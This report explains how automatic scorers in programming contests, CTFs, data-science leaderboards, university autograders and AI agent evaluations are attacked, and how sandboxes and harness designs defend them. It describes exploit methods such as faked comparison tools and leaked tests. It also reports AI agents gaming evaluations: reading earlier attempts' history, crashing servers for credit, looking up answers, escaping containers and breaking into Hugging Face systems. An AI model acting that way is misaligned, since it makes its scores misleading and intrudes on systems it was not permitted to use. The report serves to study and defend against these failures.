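# Attacks on scoring systems, from programming and hacking contests to AI agent evaluations

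## How automatic scoring works and where it can be attacked

Automatic scoring uses software instead of human judges to decide whether a piece of work is right and how many points it earns. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces it to 1961, when the first systems for judging programs appeared at Stanford University. Programming contests, university courses, hacking competitions and machine-learning contests now depend on it, as do most tests of what AI models can do.

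Contestants have cheated and hacked these systems for decades, and organizers have built defenses in response. AI agents (AI models that act through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps) now do similar things to the systems that test them. The subject became urgent in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while searching for material related to their tasks, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Grades the Agent?*

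Two terms recur throughout. An evaluation harness is the software and machines that give a contestant or agent a task, run its work and compute a score. The scorer is the part of the harness that decides whether an answer is right and how many points it earns. (Many AI papers call it a grader.)

### One submission, from task to score

Suppose a contest asks for a program that puts a list of city names into alphabetical order.

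The harness first gives the contestant the task, which includes a written statement, perhaps a few sample lists and, for an AI agent, a computer to work on. The organizer withholds other lists and their correctly sorted versions, and trusts that no copy has reached the contestant through a forgotten file, an old web page or a model's training data. The organizer also relies on the wording of the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, reviewed its past tests and found that on one set of security challenges it had never told the models not to look up walkthroughs online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the center then rewrote its instructions.

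Next, the harness runs the submitted work. According to Wasik and colleagues, the system compiles the program if necessary, runs it on each hidden test, and checks whether it finished without errors, stayed within its time and memory limits, and produced output that fits the problem's rules. Because this means executing a stranger's code, organizers use a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep submitted programs or agents away from everything outside it. They rely on the sandbox to contain the code. They also rely on the compiler, since a submission can cause trouble before it runs, for example by forcing an extremely long compilation.

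Automatic scoring also depends on nothing useful remaining from earlier runs. The AI developer Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every attempt. Its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the record of code changes left by previous attempts. Coding agents also make this step harder because they submit a modified environment, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, rather than the single program a contestant submits in a programming contest.

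Then the scorer compares the output with the hidden answers. The organizer assumes that the program really produced that output and that matching output means the job is done. The first assumption is weak in many agent benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), because the result depends on tests, tools, files and reports that the agent can access. The second can fail even when nobody tampers with anything. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes by saying that the flight is booked. A scorer that reads only that message can't tell whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

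Finally, the harness stores and displays the score. The organizer now trusts the database, the accounts that tie a score to a person, and the page with the ranking. OWASP, a software-security foundation, runs a hacking contest whose *Rules & Code of Conduct* puts the scoring pipeline, the leaderboard and other contestants' work off limits. Even without a break-in, every score a contestant sees reveals a little about the hidden answers.

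### Three kinds of contest and an agent evaluation

The sorting contest would run on an online judge, a service that compiles submitted programs and runs them against hidden tests. The best-known contest of this type is the International Collegiate Programming Contest. University teams get five hours to solve 8 to 13 problems, and a live ranking shows who is ahead. More than 40,000 students took part in its regional rounds in 2015, too many for any panel of human judges to handle in an afternoon.

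A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a security contest in which players break into prepared systems to find hidden strings, called flags, which they submit as proof of success. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, explain that flags follow a standard format so that players know when they have solved a challenge and no judge has to look at their work. A flag proves only that the player has the string. Some organizers use a joke or a play on words as the flag, and players who have recovered half of it can sometimes guess the rest.

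In a data-science contest with a leaderboard, contestants receive examples without the correct labels and submit predictions. Kaggle is the most widely used platform for such contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, describes how Kaggle divides the hidden labels into two parts and shuffles the examples together, so that contestants should not know which part an example belongs to. Kaggle scores every submission on both parts. During the contest it shows only the ranking on one part, the public leaderboard. At the end it reveals the ranking on the other part, the private leaderboard, which determines the winner.

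AI agent evaluations borrow from all of these. Some give the agent a bug report from a real software project and run the project's tests on the repaired code. Others put the agent in a simulated network and ask it for a flag.

| | Online judge | CTF | Data-science leaderboard | AI agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness hands out | Problem statement | Files or a server to break into | Examples without labels | Task, tools and a computer |
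| Harness runs the contestant's work | Yes | Usually not | In some contests | Yes |
| Scorer compares it with | Expected outputs | The flag | Hidden labels | Tests, a flag or another check |
| Score visible during the contest | Yes | Yes | Public part only | Usually to the tester only |

A security evaluation for agents therefore runs untrusted work on the organizer's machines, as an online judge does, and the agent's task is to break into a system, as in a CTF. Organizers of most CTFs don't have to host the attackers, because the players work on their own laptops.

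### The exploit classes

Six classes cover the ways of gaining points in the cases ahead, and a seventh covers harm to the contest itself. The examples are invented and continue to use the city names.

In an *answer leak*, the test-taker can access the answers or data that reveal them. In a sorting contest, for example, the correctly sorted lists might be in a folder that the contestant's program can open. Hamin and Edelman call much the same thing "solution contamination" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a summary of CAISI's review.

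In *score probing*, a contestant uses repeated scores to learn about the hidden answers, without needing access to any file. She swaps two names in her output, submits again and checks whether her score changes.

A *weak check* is a scorer that accepts output that doesn't show the task was done. For example, a scorer might count the cities in the output without checking their order. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it was supposed to summarize and stopped without writing anything. The harness gave the empty submission a perfect score, even though its own validity check had marked the submission invalid. The agent had not tried to exploit anything. Programming contests have a milder version, in which an incorrect algorithm earns a very good score because the hidden tests happen to omit the inputs on which it fails.

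*Scorer tampering* means changing the code, process or record that produces the score. For example, a submitted sorting program could rewrite the results file to mark every test as passed.

An *isolation failure* occurs when a submission or agent reaches the host machine, other contestants or the internet when it should not. For example, the sorting program contacts a website and has the list sorted there. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, uses the term more broadly for any setup in which agent and evaluator share an environment. Sharing an environment makes scorer tampering easier, but this report uses the term only when a submission or agent crosses a boundary that the organizer meant to keep closed.

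*Forbidden help* means contestants or agents breaking the rules by sharing answers or working together. For example, two people who entered separately might submit the same sorting program.

The seventh class, *denial of service*, makes the harness unusable without raising anybody's score. For example, a submission can fill the judge's disk so that nobody gets a result. Even carefully built scorers can be vulnerable. While converting existing benchmarks to a more secure design, Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own trusted components used a number supplied by the submission to decide how much memory to reserve, so a large enough number could have exhausted the host's memory.

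A single exploit can belong to several classes. For example, an isolation failure often leads to an answer leak. Denial of service can also earn points if the scorer's check is weak. In CAISI's tests, some agents that were supposed to exploit a particular known flaw in a server instead crashed it with a generic flood or overload, and the scorer gave them credit.

### Loopholes, broken rules and attacks

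People use "cheating" for all of these attacks, even though the differences between them matter when an organizer decides how to handle a case.

A loophole is a route that the rules leave open by accident. The security writer Bruce Schneier defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted, and his standard example is the tax loophole. Schneier (2023), in *The Big Idea*, also mentions the six-wheeled car that the Tyrrell team brought to Formula One in the 1970s, which broke no rule until the sport banned such cars in 1983. An agent found a similar opening in CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight one another. The task was to design one strong fighter, but the harness played 100 rounds in a row against the same opponent and let fighters keep a memory between rounds. The agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies early on and then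 stayed with whichever was winning. This broke no stated rule, and some readers will consider it good play, but *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* counts it as a misleading result because the program would not carry over to a different opponent or to a harness without memory between rounds.

Organizers can turn a loophole into a violation by writing a rule against it. CAISI did this for the crashed servers. Its old instructions did not say that the agent had to use the specified flaw. Under the new ones, causing the outcome any other way counts as a failure. Many violations involve no hacking. picoCTF's *Competition Rules*, for a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for school students, forbid sharing solutions with other teams and asking people on the internet to solve a problem, but allow teams to use any tool they find online.

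An attack on a computer system can be a crime. The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to punish intentional, unauthorized access to an information system when the intruder infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under the Directive, breaching a website's terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, and neither should testing a system's security at its owner's request. Permission therefore separates a CTF from an intrusion. picoCTF invites students to hack its designated targets but treats the same techniques as cheating when students use them against the scoring server, another team or any other machine. An organizer can permit attacks only on systems it controls, so that permission does not cover an agent that leaves the sandbox and enters another company's servers.

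AI evaluators define cheating differently. CAISI says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task is implemented, even if it breaks no explicit rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions that are out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The CoreWars fighter fits CAISI's definition well, but it is doubtful whether it fits AISI's. Cheating rates from the two institutes are therefore not directly comparable. The older term *reward hacking* means that an AI model gets a high score or reward in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is about as broad as CAISI's definition.

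### Why a false score matters

A score is evidence of an ability only if earning it requires that ability. A contestant who finds the folder of sorted lists and copies them may also be able to sort, but her score doesn't show whether she can, and it won't predict how she does on a new list.

The error can be large enough to matter. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI review reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking their access to Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were available, lowered performance by about 15%. The error also distorts comparisons, because a model that keeps to the intent of the task scores lower than one that does not. Anthropic describes an accidental case in which the evaluation group METR asked agents to reach a stated threshold on some tasks, but the scorer required them to exceed it. As a result, models that ignored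 the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

Security tests complicate the argument because breaking the harness takes some of the skill they are meant to measure. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, accept this but still consider the score misleading. An agent asked to find a subtle flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library might instead escape from an ordinary container (a common, lightweight kind of sandbox) and read the answer. That shows a real ability, but a different and possibly much easier one. They conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it, which is hard to achieve when the target is well secured.

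Agents make that standard harder to meet every year. They can write and run code during the test, which gives them far more unintended routes than a model that only answers questions. AISI also describes offensive cyber capabilities as improving rapidly. Agents have already escaped from containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation and which organizers might turn to next.

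More now depends on benchmark scores. Researchers use them to direct their work, and companies use them to decide which model to deploy. A developer may also look at a model's hacking score when choosing safeguards for its release. If the model earned that score by copying flags from a website, the developer will overestimate the danger. If it got the flags by breaking out of the sandbox, deleting the run as invalid would be a worse mistake, because the model has shown a dangerous skill that the test wasn't designed to record. Evaluators must review what the model did to tell these cases apart, and AISI warns that fast release schedules may leave outside evaluators too little time for that.

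## Programming contests: judges that must run hostile code

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students. Before 1994, according to the IOI, an evaluator sat at the competitor's computer, typed in the test data and checked the output on the screen. The contest changed its grading that year, and software now compiles and runs every submission. That software has to run programs from hundreds of strangers, sometimes on a machine that also holds the answers. Contest organizers were slow to treat this as a security problem.

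### Forišek's list of attacks

Forišek, a computer scientist at Comenius University in Bratislava, found in *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006) that almost every contest used its own judging software, so developers kept repeating the same work and mistakes. Most had given little thought to whether anyone could trust the result. Forišek argued that they should design a contest system like any other secure IT system, since it too has to restrict access to information and protect stored results.

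The Common Criteria, an international framework, helps designers of secure systems work out which protective measures their security requirements call for. It covers threats that many systems share, but nobody had published a list of the threats specific to contests, so Forišek wrote one. He knew that contestants had tried many of the attacks on his list, and he tried almost all of them himself on test installations of various contest systems. He grouped them by whether they happen while the judge compiles the submission, while it runs the program, or at any other point in the contest.

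A judge that sets no time limit on the compiler may stop testing everyone else's work during a very long compilation. The IOI adopted such a limit after an honest contestant submitted a program that took about 90 seconds to compile. Other source files make the compiler use up the machine's memory, and the operating system may then kill whichever process next requests more. The compiler can also leak answers because it reads files. If the organizer's solution is on the same machine, a contestant who guesses its location may get the compiler to include it in the submission. Forišek recommended running the compiler under the same restrictions as the submissions and keeping most secret material off that machine. Honest code can also overload a compiler. For its 2025 contest, the IOI warned that recent versions of the standard C++ compiler may use excessive resources on some programs that set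 up large data structures.

The most striking incident Forišek describes happened during execution. One judge ran each submission on several inputs and then called an ordinary file-comparison tool to check the output against the correct answers. An attacker submitted a program that, instead of solving the problem, put a fake comparison tool where the judge would find it. The fake reported a perfect match and then removed itself, so later submissions were judged normally and nothing looked wrong. The organizers had assumed that a submission could affect only its own output, but it could also write to the place from which the judge took its tools. A milder version of the same weakness let a program save partial results in a temporary file during one test and reuse them in the next, which made it look faster than it was. Forišek concluded that almost anything a correct program doesn't need can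 help somebody harm the system.

To block dangerous behavior, many judges of the time searched the source code for the names of forbidden system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another process). Forišek got past this check on several systems. He advised developers to monitor what the program does while it runs, an approach sandbox designers were already working on.

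The remaining attacks don't require a clever program. A contestant who can monitor the network may intercept a rival's submission and submit it as her own. At one international competition, someone tried to use another contestant's password to access his work. A 500-page print job can use up the paper in the only printer. The countermeasures are ordinary and include encrypted connections, network switches that let contestants' machines connect only to the server, activity logs, and a limit on printed pages.

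### The clock as part of the scorer

In most programming contests, a correct program loses points if it runs too slowly, so a contestant can gain by falsifying either a program's output or its run time.

In the crudest method Forišek describes, the program hands its work to a second process and waits, which works when the judge times only the process it started. A subtler method relied on how Linux measured run time. Reading the clock at every switch between programs seemed too slow, so Linux checked which process was running at each clock tick and counted the whole tick as that process's run time. A program that was asleep at every tick would show a run time close to zero, however much it had computed in between. Forišek got this to work on an unmodified Linux system, but the Slovak contest system used a modified version that measured time exactly.

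*Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) revisited the list fifteen years later. Martin Mareš, who teaches at Charles University in Prague, had served on the IOI's technical committee, where he heard about attacks that organizers had discussed only among themselves. He considers the sampling trick obsolete because Linux switched in 2007 to a scheduler that reads the hardware clock directly, and every contest that updated its operating system got the fix. Mareš says that such attacks were quite popular in the past, but neither he nor Forišek names a contest in which a falsified run time changed the result.

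Contestants can still exploit the time limit by splitting a program's work among several processor cores. The judge can add up the time used on all of them, but the program may still gain an advantage because each group of cores has its own fast cache memory. Mareš roughly estimates that main memory takes about five times as long to reach as the nearest large cache, and a more distant cache about three times as long. A program whose data slightly exceed one cache can therefore run faster by using several. The organizer can prevent this by restricting the sandbox to a single core.

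Python is much slower than C++, so some organizers give Python programs more time. Mareš shows that a contestant can exploit this by packing a compiled C++ program inside a Python one to get the longer time limit. Organizers can restrict the size of the source code or stop programs from executing files they have written, but he expects that variants would still get through, and that some would look so innocent that a rule against them would be hard to apply.

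Time measurements must also be fair to honest contestants. If a processor's speed varies with its workload, the same program can exceed the time limit on one run and finish within it on the next. For its 2025 contest, the IOI used grading machines identical to the contestants' machines and switched off the features that vary processor speed or share a core between tasks.

### From watching a program to confining it

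Early contest sandboxes did roughly what Forišek recommended. They stopped the program at each system call, had a supervising process inspect the request, and then either let the program continue or killed it. These tracing sandboxes work for a program with a single thread (one sequence of instructions running at a time), but can fail when there are two. One thread makes a system call to open a harmless file, the supervisor approves it, and the other thread changes the file name in memory before the operating system acts on the request. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and Mareš considers it almost impossible to avoid in this design. Contests that want to offer Java can't solve this by forbidding threads, because Java's own runtime starts several.

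Tracing also slowed programs down. In *A New Contest Sandbox*, Mareš and Blackham (2012) timed a program that made a million system calls. It took 3.56 seconds without a sandbox and 9.26 seconds in a sandbox that used tracing. The delay hardly matters for most tasks, which need at most 10,000 calls, but a task in which the program keeps exchanging messages with the judge can easily need a million.

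Their replacement, Isolate, took 3.56 seconds, the same as running without a sandbox. It leaves most system calls alone and restricts what they can reach. It does this with two features that Linux developers had built to divide up large servers. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some part of the system, such as the files or the network. A control group tracks the total resources a group of processes uses and can cap them.

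Mareš and Blackham's manual, *ISOLATE(1)*, describes a run in five steps. The judge creates a sandbox with a fresh working directory, copies in the compiled program and its input, runs the program under chosen limits, retrieves the output, and deletes what is left. During the run, Isolate handles the main dangers as follows.

| What the program might try | What Isolate does |
|---|---|
| Interfere with other processes | Gives it a separate process list, so that it cannot reach processes outside |
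| Read test data or system files | Shows it only selected directories, nearly all of them read-only |
| Contact a website or another contestant | Gives it a network with no connection to the outside |
| Compute for too long | Kills it at a limit on processor time |
| Sleep and block the judge | Kills it at a second, much higher limit on elapsed time |
| Use up memory or start endless processes | Caps memory and, by default, allows one process |
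| Fill the disk | Applies a disk quota, if the organizer sets one |

Elapsed time has its own limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time and would never reach the processor-time limit. An organizer who allows several processes has to turn on control groups, since the ordinary limits apply to each process separately.

Several of these measures protect against denial of service. Mareš says this rarely happens on purpose at on-site contests, where contestants have nothing to gain from it, but is more common on the internet and in practice sessions, when students test the system's limits. The restriction on files matters more for the scores. Mareš reports that secret inputs, and even correct outputs, have surprisingly often been readable on the disk because of an organizer's configuration mistake. Isolate makes this mistake less likely because an organizer has to choose to expose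 a directory. However, an organizer can still expose secret files through the compiler. Compilers need many files in unexpected places, so it is tempting to let them read large parts of the disk, and Mareš shows that a submission can obtain whatever its compiler can read.

Mareš and Blackham, in *isolate*, name the contest system CMS as the sandbox's most prominent user, and the IOI ran its 2025 contest on CMS. The Mexican olympiad's platform, described by Chávez, González and Ponce (2014) in *omegaUp*, instead uses a sandbox from Google's ChromiumOS project. Wasik and colleagues found that judging systems in general had moved toward containers and virtual machines. They considered most of Forišek's remedies outdated by then, although the causes of the problems had not changed.

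Mareš and Blackham did not claim that Isolate's protection was complete. They had checked the list of Linux system calls for dangers, but noted that proving they had found them all would require proving the whole Linux kernel correct. They also expected that later versions of Linux might add kinds of objects that no namespace covered. The current manual lists several objects that Linux doesn't separate properly, including its store for cryptographic keys and its locks on shared files. Two sandboxes could use these to pass information, whether they ran at the same time or one after the other. Isolate now blocks the system calls involved, which brings back a little of the old filtering.

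### Keeping the checker away from the submission

A sandbox protects the machine from the code running inside it, but it doesn't protect any part of the scorer that runs in the same sandbox. For years, the IOI ran part of its scorer this way.

Since 2010, IOI contestants have written functions that the organizer's code calls, instead of whole programs that read and write files. In Mareš's example, the organizer's code picks a secret number between 0 and 1,000,000, and the contestant's function has to find it with at most 20 questions of the form "is it less than this?" (Twenty is just enough if each question halves the range, since 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576.) Contestants needn't worry about file formats, and calling a function is much faster than sending messages between programs. But the compiler joins both pieces into a single program, so the contestant's code can read and change the memory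 that holds the secret number and the count of questions.

The organizers' checker ran in the same process as the submission, so they tried to protect it with secrecy. They gave their internal functions names that were hard to guess, scrambled the input file, and had their code write a secret string into the output so that a forged result would stand out. These measures made cheating harder, but Mareš reports that some cheating at past IOIs still succeeded. He explains that hiding can't work in the end because a submission doesn't have to find the counter that tracks its questions. It can copy the checker's entire memory before asking them and restore the copy afterwards, which erases the record. A submission may also supply its own version of a standard function the checker relies on. Organizers can block that substitution by building the program in two stages, but Mareš calls attempts to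 repair the arrangement futile, because nobody can maintain a proper security boundary between two pieces of machine code inside one process.

Mareš's alternative is to move the checker out of the sandbox. If a task only requires a program to read input and produce output, the judge can check the output outside the sandbox after the program has stopped. For an interactive task, the checker can run as a separate process outside the sandbox and exchange messages with the submission, which keeps the counter in memory that the contestant's code cannot reach. Messages may be too slow for tasks with extremely frequent exchanges. For these, Mareš suggests a small block of shared memory, from which the checker copies each message before examining it, but he says that this needs more work. University autograders that load a student's code next to the tests have the same weakness as a checker inside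 the sandbox.

### The Judge0 flaws

Even with the checker outside the sandbox, the judge still has to put files in and take results out. Judge0, a popular open-source system that runs submitted code for teaching sites, hiring tests and programming contests, failed at this step in 2024. Its website listed 23 clients, and Tanto Security, an Australian firm, counted more than 300 installations on the public internet. The firm's researcher Daniel Cooper found three flaws that let an attacker with sufficient access escape the sandbox and take full control of the host machine. The Hacker News' *Sandbox Escape Vulnerabilities* (2024) gives their severity as 10.0, 10.0 and 9.1 out of 10.

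Judge0 runs submissions in the Isolate sandbox, but the three flaws were in the code and settings around it. Two arose because some of Judge0's code ran outside the sandbox and handled files in a directory the submission could alter, without checking for symbolic links. The third came from a default setting. Isolate normally blocks network access, but Judge0 let submissions turn it back on, and they could then reach Judge0's own database over the internal network.

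The damage could spread because Judge0 ran in a container with special privileges over the host. Herman Došilović, who develops Judge0, said an attacker would have complete access to the database, the internal networks, the web server and any other application on the machine. For a contest, this would probably include the hidden tests and the scores. *ISOLATE(1)* now advises against running Isolate in containers and says that doing so will probably require such privileges.

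Cooper reported the first flaw on March 4, 2024, and Došilović patched it two days later. The patched application ran under a less powerful account but still wrote to files that a submission could redirect. Cooper found a way around the patch by March 8. Došilović fixed that on March 9 and closed another bypass on March 10. He released version 1.13.1, with fixes for all three flaws, on April 18. Cooper had no working attack left but was not entirely satisfied, because the application could still write files outside the sandbox. Došilović had told him he preferred not to make major changes to the code unless necessary.

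Cooper tested the flaws on his own installation, so his findings don't show that anyone rigged a contest. They support Mareš's recommendation that the interface between the sandbox and the trusted part of a judge be narrow and well defined. Organizers who add convenient scripts around a good sandbox may be less safe than they think.

### What contestants learn from the verdicts

Even if a submission can't reach the answers, the checker or the network, the judge still has to report a result to the contestant. This makes score probing possible, because a program can read the secret test data and deliberately behave in a way that reveals something about the data in the report.

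Mareš estimates how much information about the test data a submission can leak, using the example of a judge that reports time and memory for each test, with limits of 5 seconds and 256 megabytes. A program can choose any of 256 levels of memory use, which encodes 8 bits. Time is noisier, so he allows only steps of a tenth of a second, which gives 49 distinguishable values, or a little over 5 bits. One submission therefore reveals about 13 bits per test, or about 130 bits over ten tests. Since contests usually limit the number of submissions, a contestant can't copy out a large test file this way, but can learn how big the inputs are and some of their basic characteristics. Forišek had already found the attack very successful on problems where each answer is yes or no, since a contestant can then write a wrong program that happens to fit the known tests.

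Neither of them thinks organizers can close this channel entirely, but organizers can narrow it by reporting only the longest time, the highest memory use and the number of tests passed. This also takes away the detailed report that helps honest contestants find their own mistakes.

The IOI added a rule that, in its 2021 version, forbids contestants to reverse engineer the test data and build solutions adapted to it. A policy document of the ISC, the contest's scientific committee, quotes this version. The rule applies only if the submission would solve significantly fewer test cases on different data. The committee can therefore judge the program without having to prove what the contestant intended, although someone still has to decide what counts as "significantly" fewer.

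### Weak tests and the Codeforces hacking rule

A wrong program can also pass without any probing. It stays within its limits, opens no forbidden files and prints the expected output, so the sandbox does not stop it. Wasik and colleagues cite another paper by Forišek from 2006 that presents several such cases from the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. One risky type of problem was searching for a short text inside a longer one. If an organizer fills the long texts with random letters, a phrase of more than a few letters will almost never occur there by chance, so a program that looks in a few places and then answers "no" will usually be right.

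Better tests are the obvious remedy, but the organizer has to write them before seeing the programs. Codeforces, a large online judge, has a hacking rule that lets contestants earn points by finding a test that breaks a rival's program. According to a blog post by SakibSibly, a Codeforces user, a contestant submits a "hack" against someone else's solution, and the system confirms or rejects it. The attacker supplies only an input, so this kind of hacking has little to do with breaking into computers. Someone who has read a program can see which shortcut it takes and build an input that makes the shortcut fail, while the organizer could only have guessed at that input. The rule gives skilled and competitive people a legitimate reason to look for weak checks, and each successful hack exposes a case that the official tests missed.

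Hacking also creates a new way to cheat. A user named SakibSibly noticed odd hacks on the easiest problem of one contest. Some submissions contained a deliberate error that appeared only in a case too unusual for the official tests to include. The judge accepted them, and low-rated accounts then hacked them by triggering the error. The accounts that had submitted the faulty programs had no rating to lose. SakibSibly reproduced the trick in a contest to confirm that the judge would accept such a program, and left it to the community to decide what was going on. One user's observations don't establish how common this is. If the accounts were working together, they were giving each other forbidden help, but a system that only checks whether a program fails on the submitted input would still accept the hack.

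## University autograders: student code beside the tests

A university autograder runs students' programs against tests and turns the results into points. It does nearly the same job as a contest judge, but many courses built theirs from tools that professional programmers use to check their own code, and those programmers have no reason to fool the tests.

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one function and checks the result. It normally runs in the same process as that function. This causes no problem at a company, where programmers want to know whether their code works, but a student may only want the points. If her program shares a process with the tests, or runs in the same container with the same permissions, it may be able to read the expected answers, change the tests or alter the result before the harness collects it. Houlamy and colleagues compared evaluation frameworks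 and found that many coding benchmarks for AI agents are set up the same way.

Courses also use continuous-integration systems, which automatically build and test a program whenever its code changes. Gast, Felix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems* that courses use these systems to run untrusted code, although the systems were not made for that.

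One MIT course compared the output of students' game programs with expected results in files that a submission could overwrite. Kaashoek reports in *SEAMS* that a submission replaced every test with the easiest one and received full points. *ICLF* (2026) presents a framework for programming courses that lets students edit their own copies of the tests, then restores the teacher's versions before grading. By itself, this protects the tests only until the student's program starts running.

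### What first-year students tried

*Smart Like a Fox* (Kratzke, 2019) studied two first-semester Java courses at Lübeck University of Applied Sciences, with 113 and 79 students. Both used the Virtual Programming Lab (VPL), an add-on for the learning platform Moodle that runs submissions in a sandbox. Kratzke became suspicious after finding a line in one student's draft solution that was unrelated to the assignment and printed details of the machine it ran on.

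The system kept every version of a submission, so Kratzke could also look for experiments that students had removed before handing in the final version. Each week a script selected unusual submissions, such as those with very many versions or a sudden jump to full points, and added ten at random. Kratzke inspected these by hand, 570 out of 3,344 over the semester, and found 105 tricks of four types. The paper illustrates the types with a task to write a function that counts how often a letter occurs in a text.

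| Trick | In the letter-counting task | Cases found | Main remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Lists the known test inputs with their answers instead of counting | 66 | Randomized tests |
| Evasion | Uses a loop, dressed up as the recursion that the assignment demands | 31 | Automatic inspection of the code |
| Redirection | Passes the question on to the teacher's own solution | 6 | Separate processes, or a scan for such calls |
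| Point injection | Prints text that the scorer mistakes for a grade | 2 | Separate output for student and scorer |

Overfitting and evasion rely on a weak check. Redirection relies on an answer leak. When a submission didn't compile, VPL returned the compiler's error message to help the student, and the message could reveal that the teacher's solution was part of the same program. Point injection is scorer tampering, and it worked because VPL read grades from the same text stream that students' programs could write to. The design relied on students not knowing the grade format, although anyone could find it in the public documentation.

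Kratzke says about 15% of students exploited the automatic grading, but warns against drawing conclusions about frequency. Kratzke chose most of the samples to target suspicious work, including one of programs with unusually many conditions, a feature of overfitted solutions. Kratzke also added checks to the grader during the semester, so some tricks had little chance to recur. The stakes were low, because solving more than half the assignments only qualified a student for a test that could earn a bonus on the written exam. Kratzke worried more about large online courses that certify programming skill based on automatic grading.

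Kratzke thought the cleanest solution would be to run the student's code in its own process and compare only what it returns. That would stop redirection and injection, though not overfitting or evasion. But Kratzke knew of no unit-testing framework that worked this way, and giving up the frameworks would have meant more work for every assignment. Other fixes would have hurt the students. Hiding compiler messages would have kept them from finding their mistakes, and a Java feature that could have kept the grading code out of those messages is too difficult for beginners in their first week.

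### Eleven systems at one university

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Gast and colleagues examined 11 test systems at their own university, including one that a team member had set up. The courses using them had 57 to 770 students, and two taught computer security. Six systems combined the continuous-integration service of GitLab, a platform for storing code, with containers from a private store. One used GitLab with a custom procedure, and course staff had built the other four from scratch.

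All 11 systems had at least one weakness, and the researchers counted 13 types. Six systems did not filter the output they showed to students, so a program that could read a secret could also print it. Five left the reference solution accessible, and four let students change the file that determines which steps the system runs. In the six that used GitLab with a container store, GitLab passed the store's password to the student's program by default, which its documentation did not mention. In at least three of these, the password allowed changes to the store as well as reading. Because courses were using the systems, the researchers did not carry out complete attacks. They reported their findings to the maintainers in December 2023.

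The researchers describe three systems in detail. The first served a formal methods course with 125 students. Its container held the private tests and the reference solution, although the tests didn't need the solution. Student code ran with administrator rights, so file permissions could not have protected anything inside the container. Filtering the output would not have been enough either, because the system also reported run times. They estimated that a program could leak an access token through run times alone in about 16 minutes on average, using the kind of channel Mareš had described for contests.

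The second system was used in an introductory C course with 770 students. It fetched the private tests from a separate archive just before grading, but left the access token where a student's program could read it. The archive also contained the reference solution. Students also supplied the build instructions for their programs, and the system followed them without checking. Because the password for the container store allowed changes, one student could have replaced the environment in which the system tested everyone's work.

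The third system, for a course on low-level programming with 134 students, had the most careful design of the three. It built each submission in a restricted file system and ran it in a virtual machine, but some of the software was more than three years out of date and had published flaws that allowed an escape. The designers had also thought much less about protecting students from one another than about protecting the machine from students. The system ran every student's job under the same user account, so one job could read another student's solution or interfere with its result.

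### What else a break-in could expose

The people responsible for six of the systems then rated how serious different break-ins would be. Several weren't very worried about students reading each other's solutions, because they changed the assignments every semester and checked for plagiarism. They mostly rated access to the tests as a medium risk, and a higher one where a course reused them. They expected changes to tests or grades to show up in the logs.

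Their main concern was the host machine, which held students' personal information, databases of points and grades, and possibly material from outside the course. The educators typically didn't run this machine or know much about it. In some courses students also downloaded the grading container to their own computers, so a tampered version could have attacked those computers. Gast and colleagues add that a compromise could expose research data and security flaws under embargo (known to researchers but not yet public). Such a leak could do far more damage than a wrong grade at a university where security research and teaching share infrastructure.

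An attack can also start when an instructor opens a submitted file. According to xtra's *How We Hacked Our Way to Free 4.0s* (2026), almost all computer science courses at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo use MarkUs, a web application for submitting and grading assignments. Its preview page displayed submitted files without first removing malicious code. A file could therefore act with an instructor's rights when the instructor opened it, as OSV's *CVE-2026-28405* (2026) records. Version 2.9.1 fixed the flaw. The Toronto students who investigated MarkUs say they reported their findings and did not change anyone's grades.

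### Gradescope and Securescope

Gradescope, a commercial grading platform, supplies a container for each submission, and instructors upload their own grading code to run inside it. This division of work made a known weakness hard to fix.

In May 2016, four MIT students examined Gradescope with the company's permission. *Security Analysis of Gradescope* (Hao, Park and colleagues, 2016) reports that a submitted program could read the private tests and send them to an outside server. The company asked the students not to publish that part until it had a chance to fix the problem. Programming assignments were still a trial feature. The students called the flaws they found generally minor and the site reasonably secure.

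The weakness remained after the trial. In 2019 a student at the University of Pennsylvania showed publicly that a submission could change its own grade, and another write-up in 2020 showed that a submission could take over the whole container. Gradescope acknowledged the issues in 2020 but said it would be difficult to fix them and stay compatible with most of the grading code instructors had written. It was looking into cutting off network access. In February 2023 a Stanford student tested the platform's current container and reproduced all the earlier findings. Student code still ran with administrator rights and could reach the internet.

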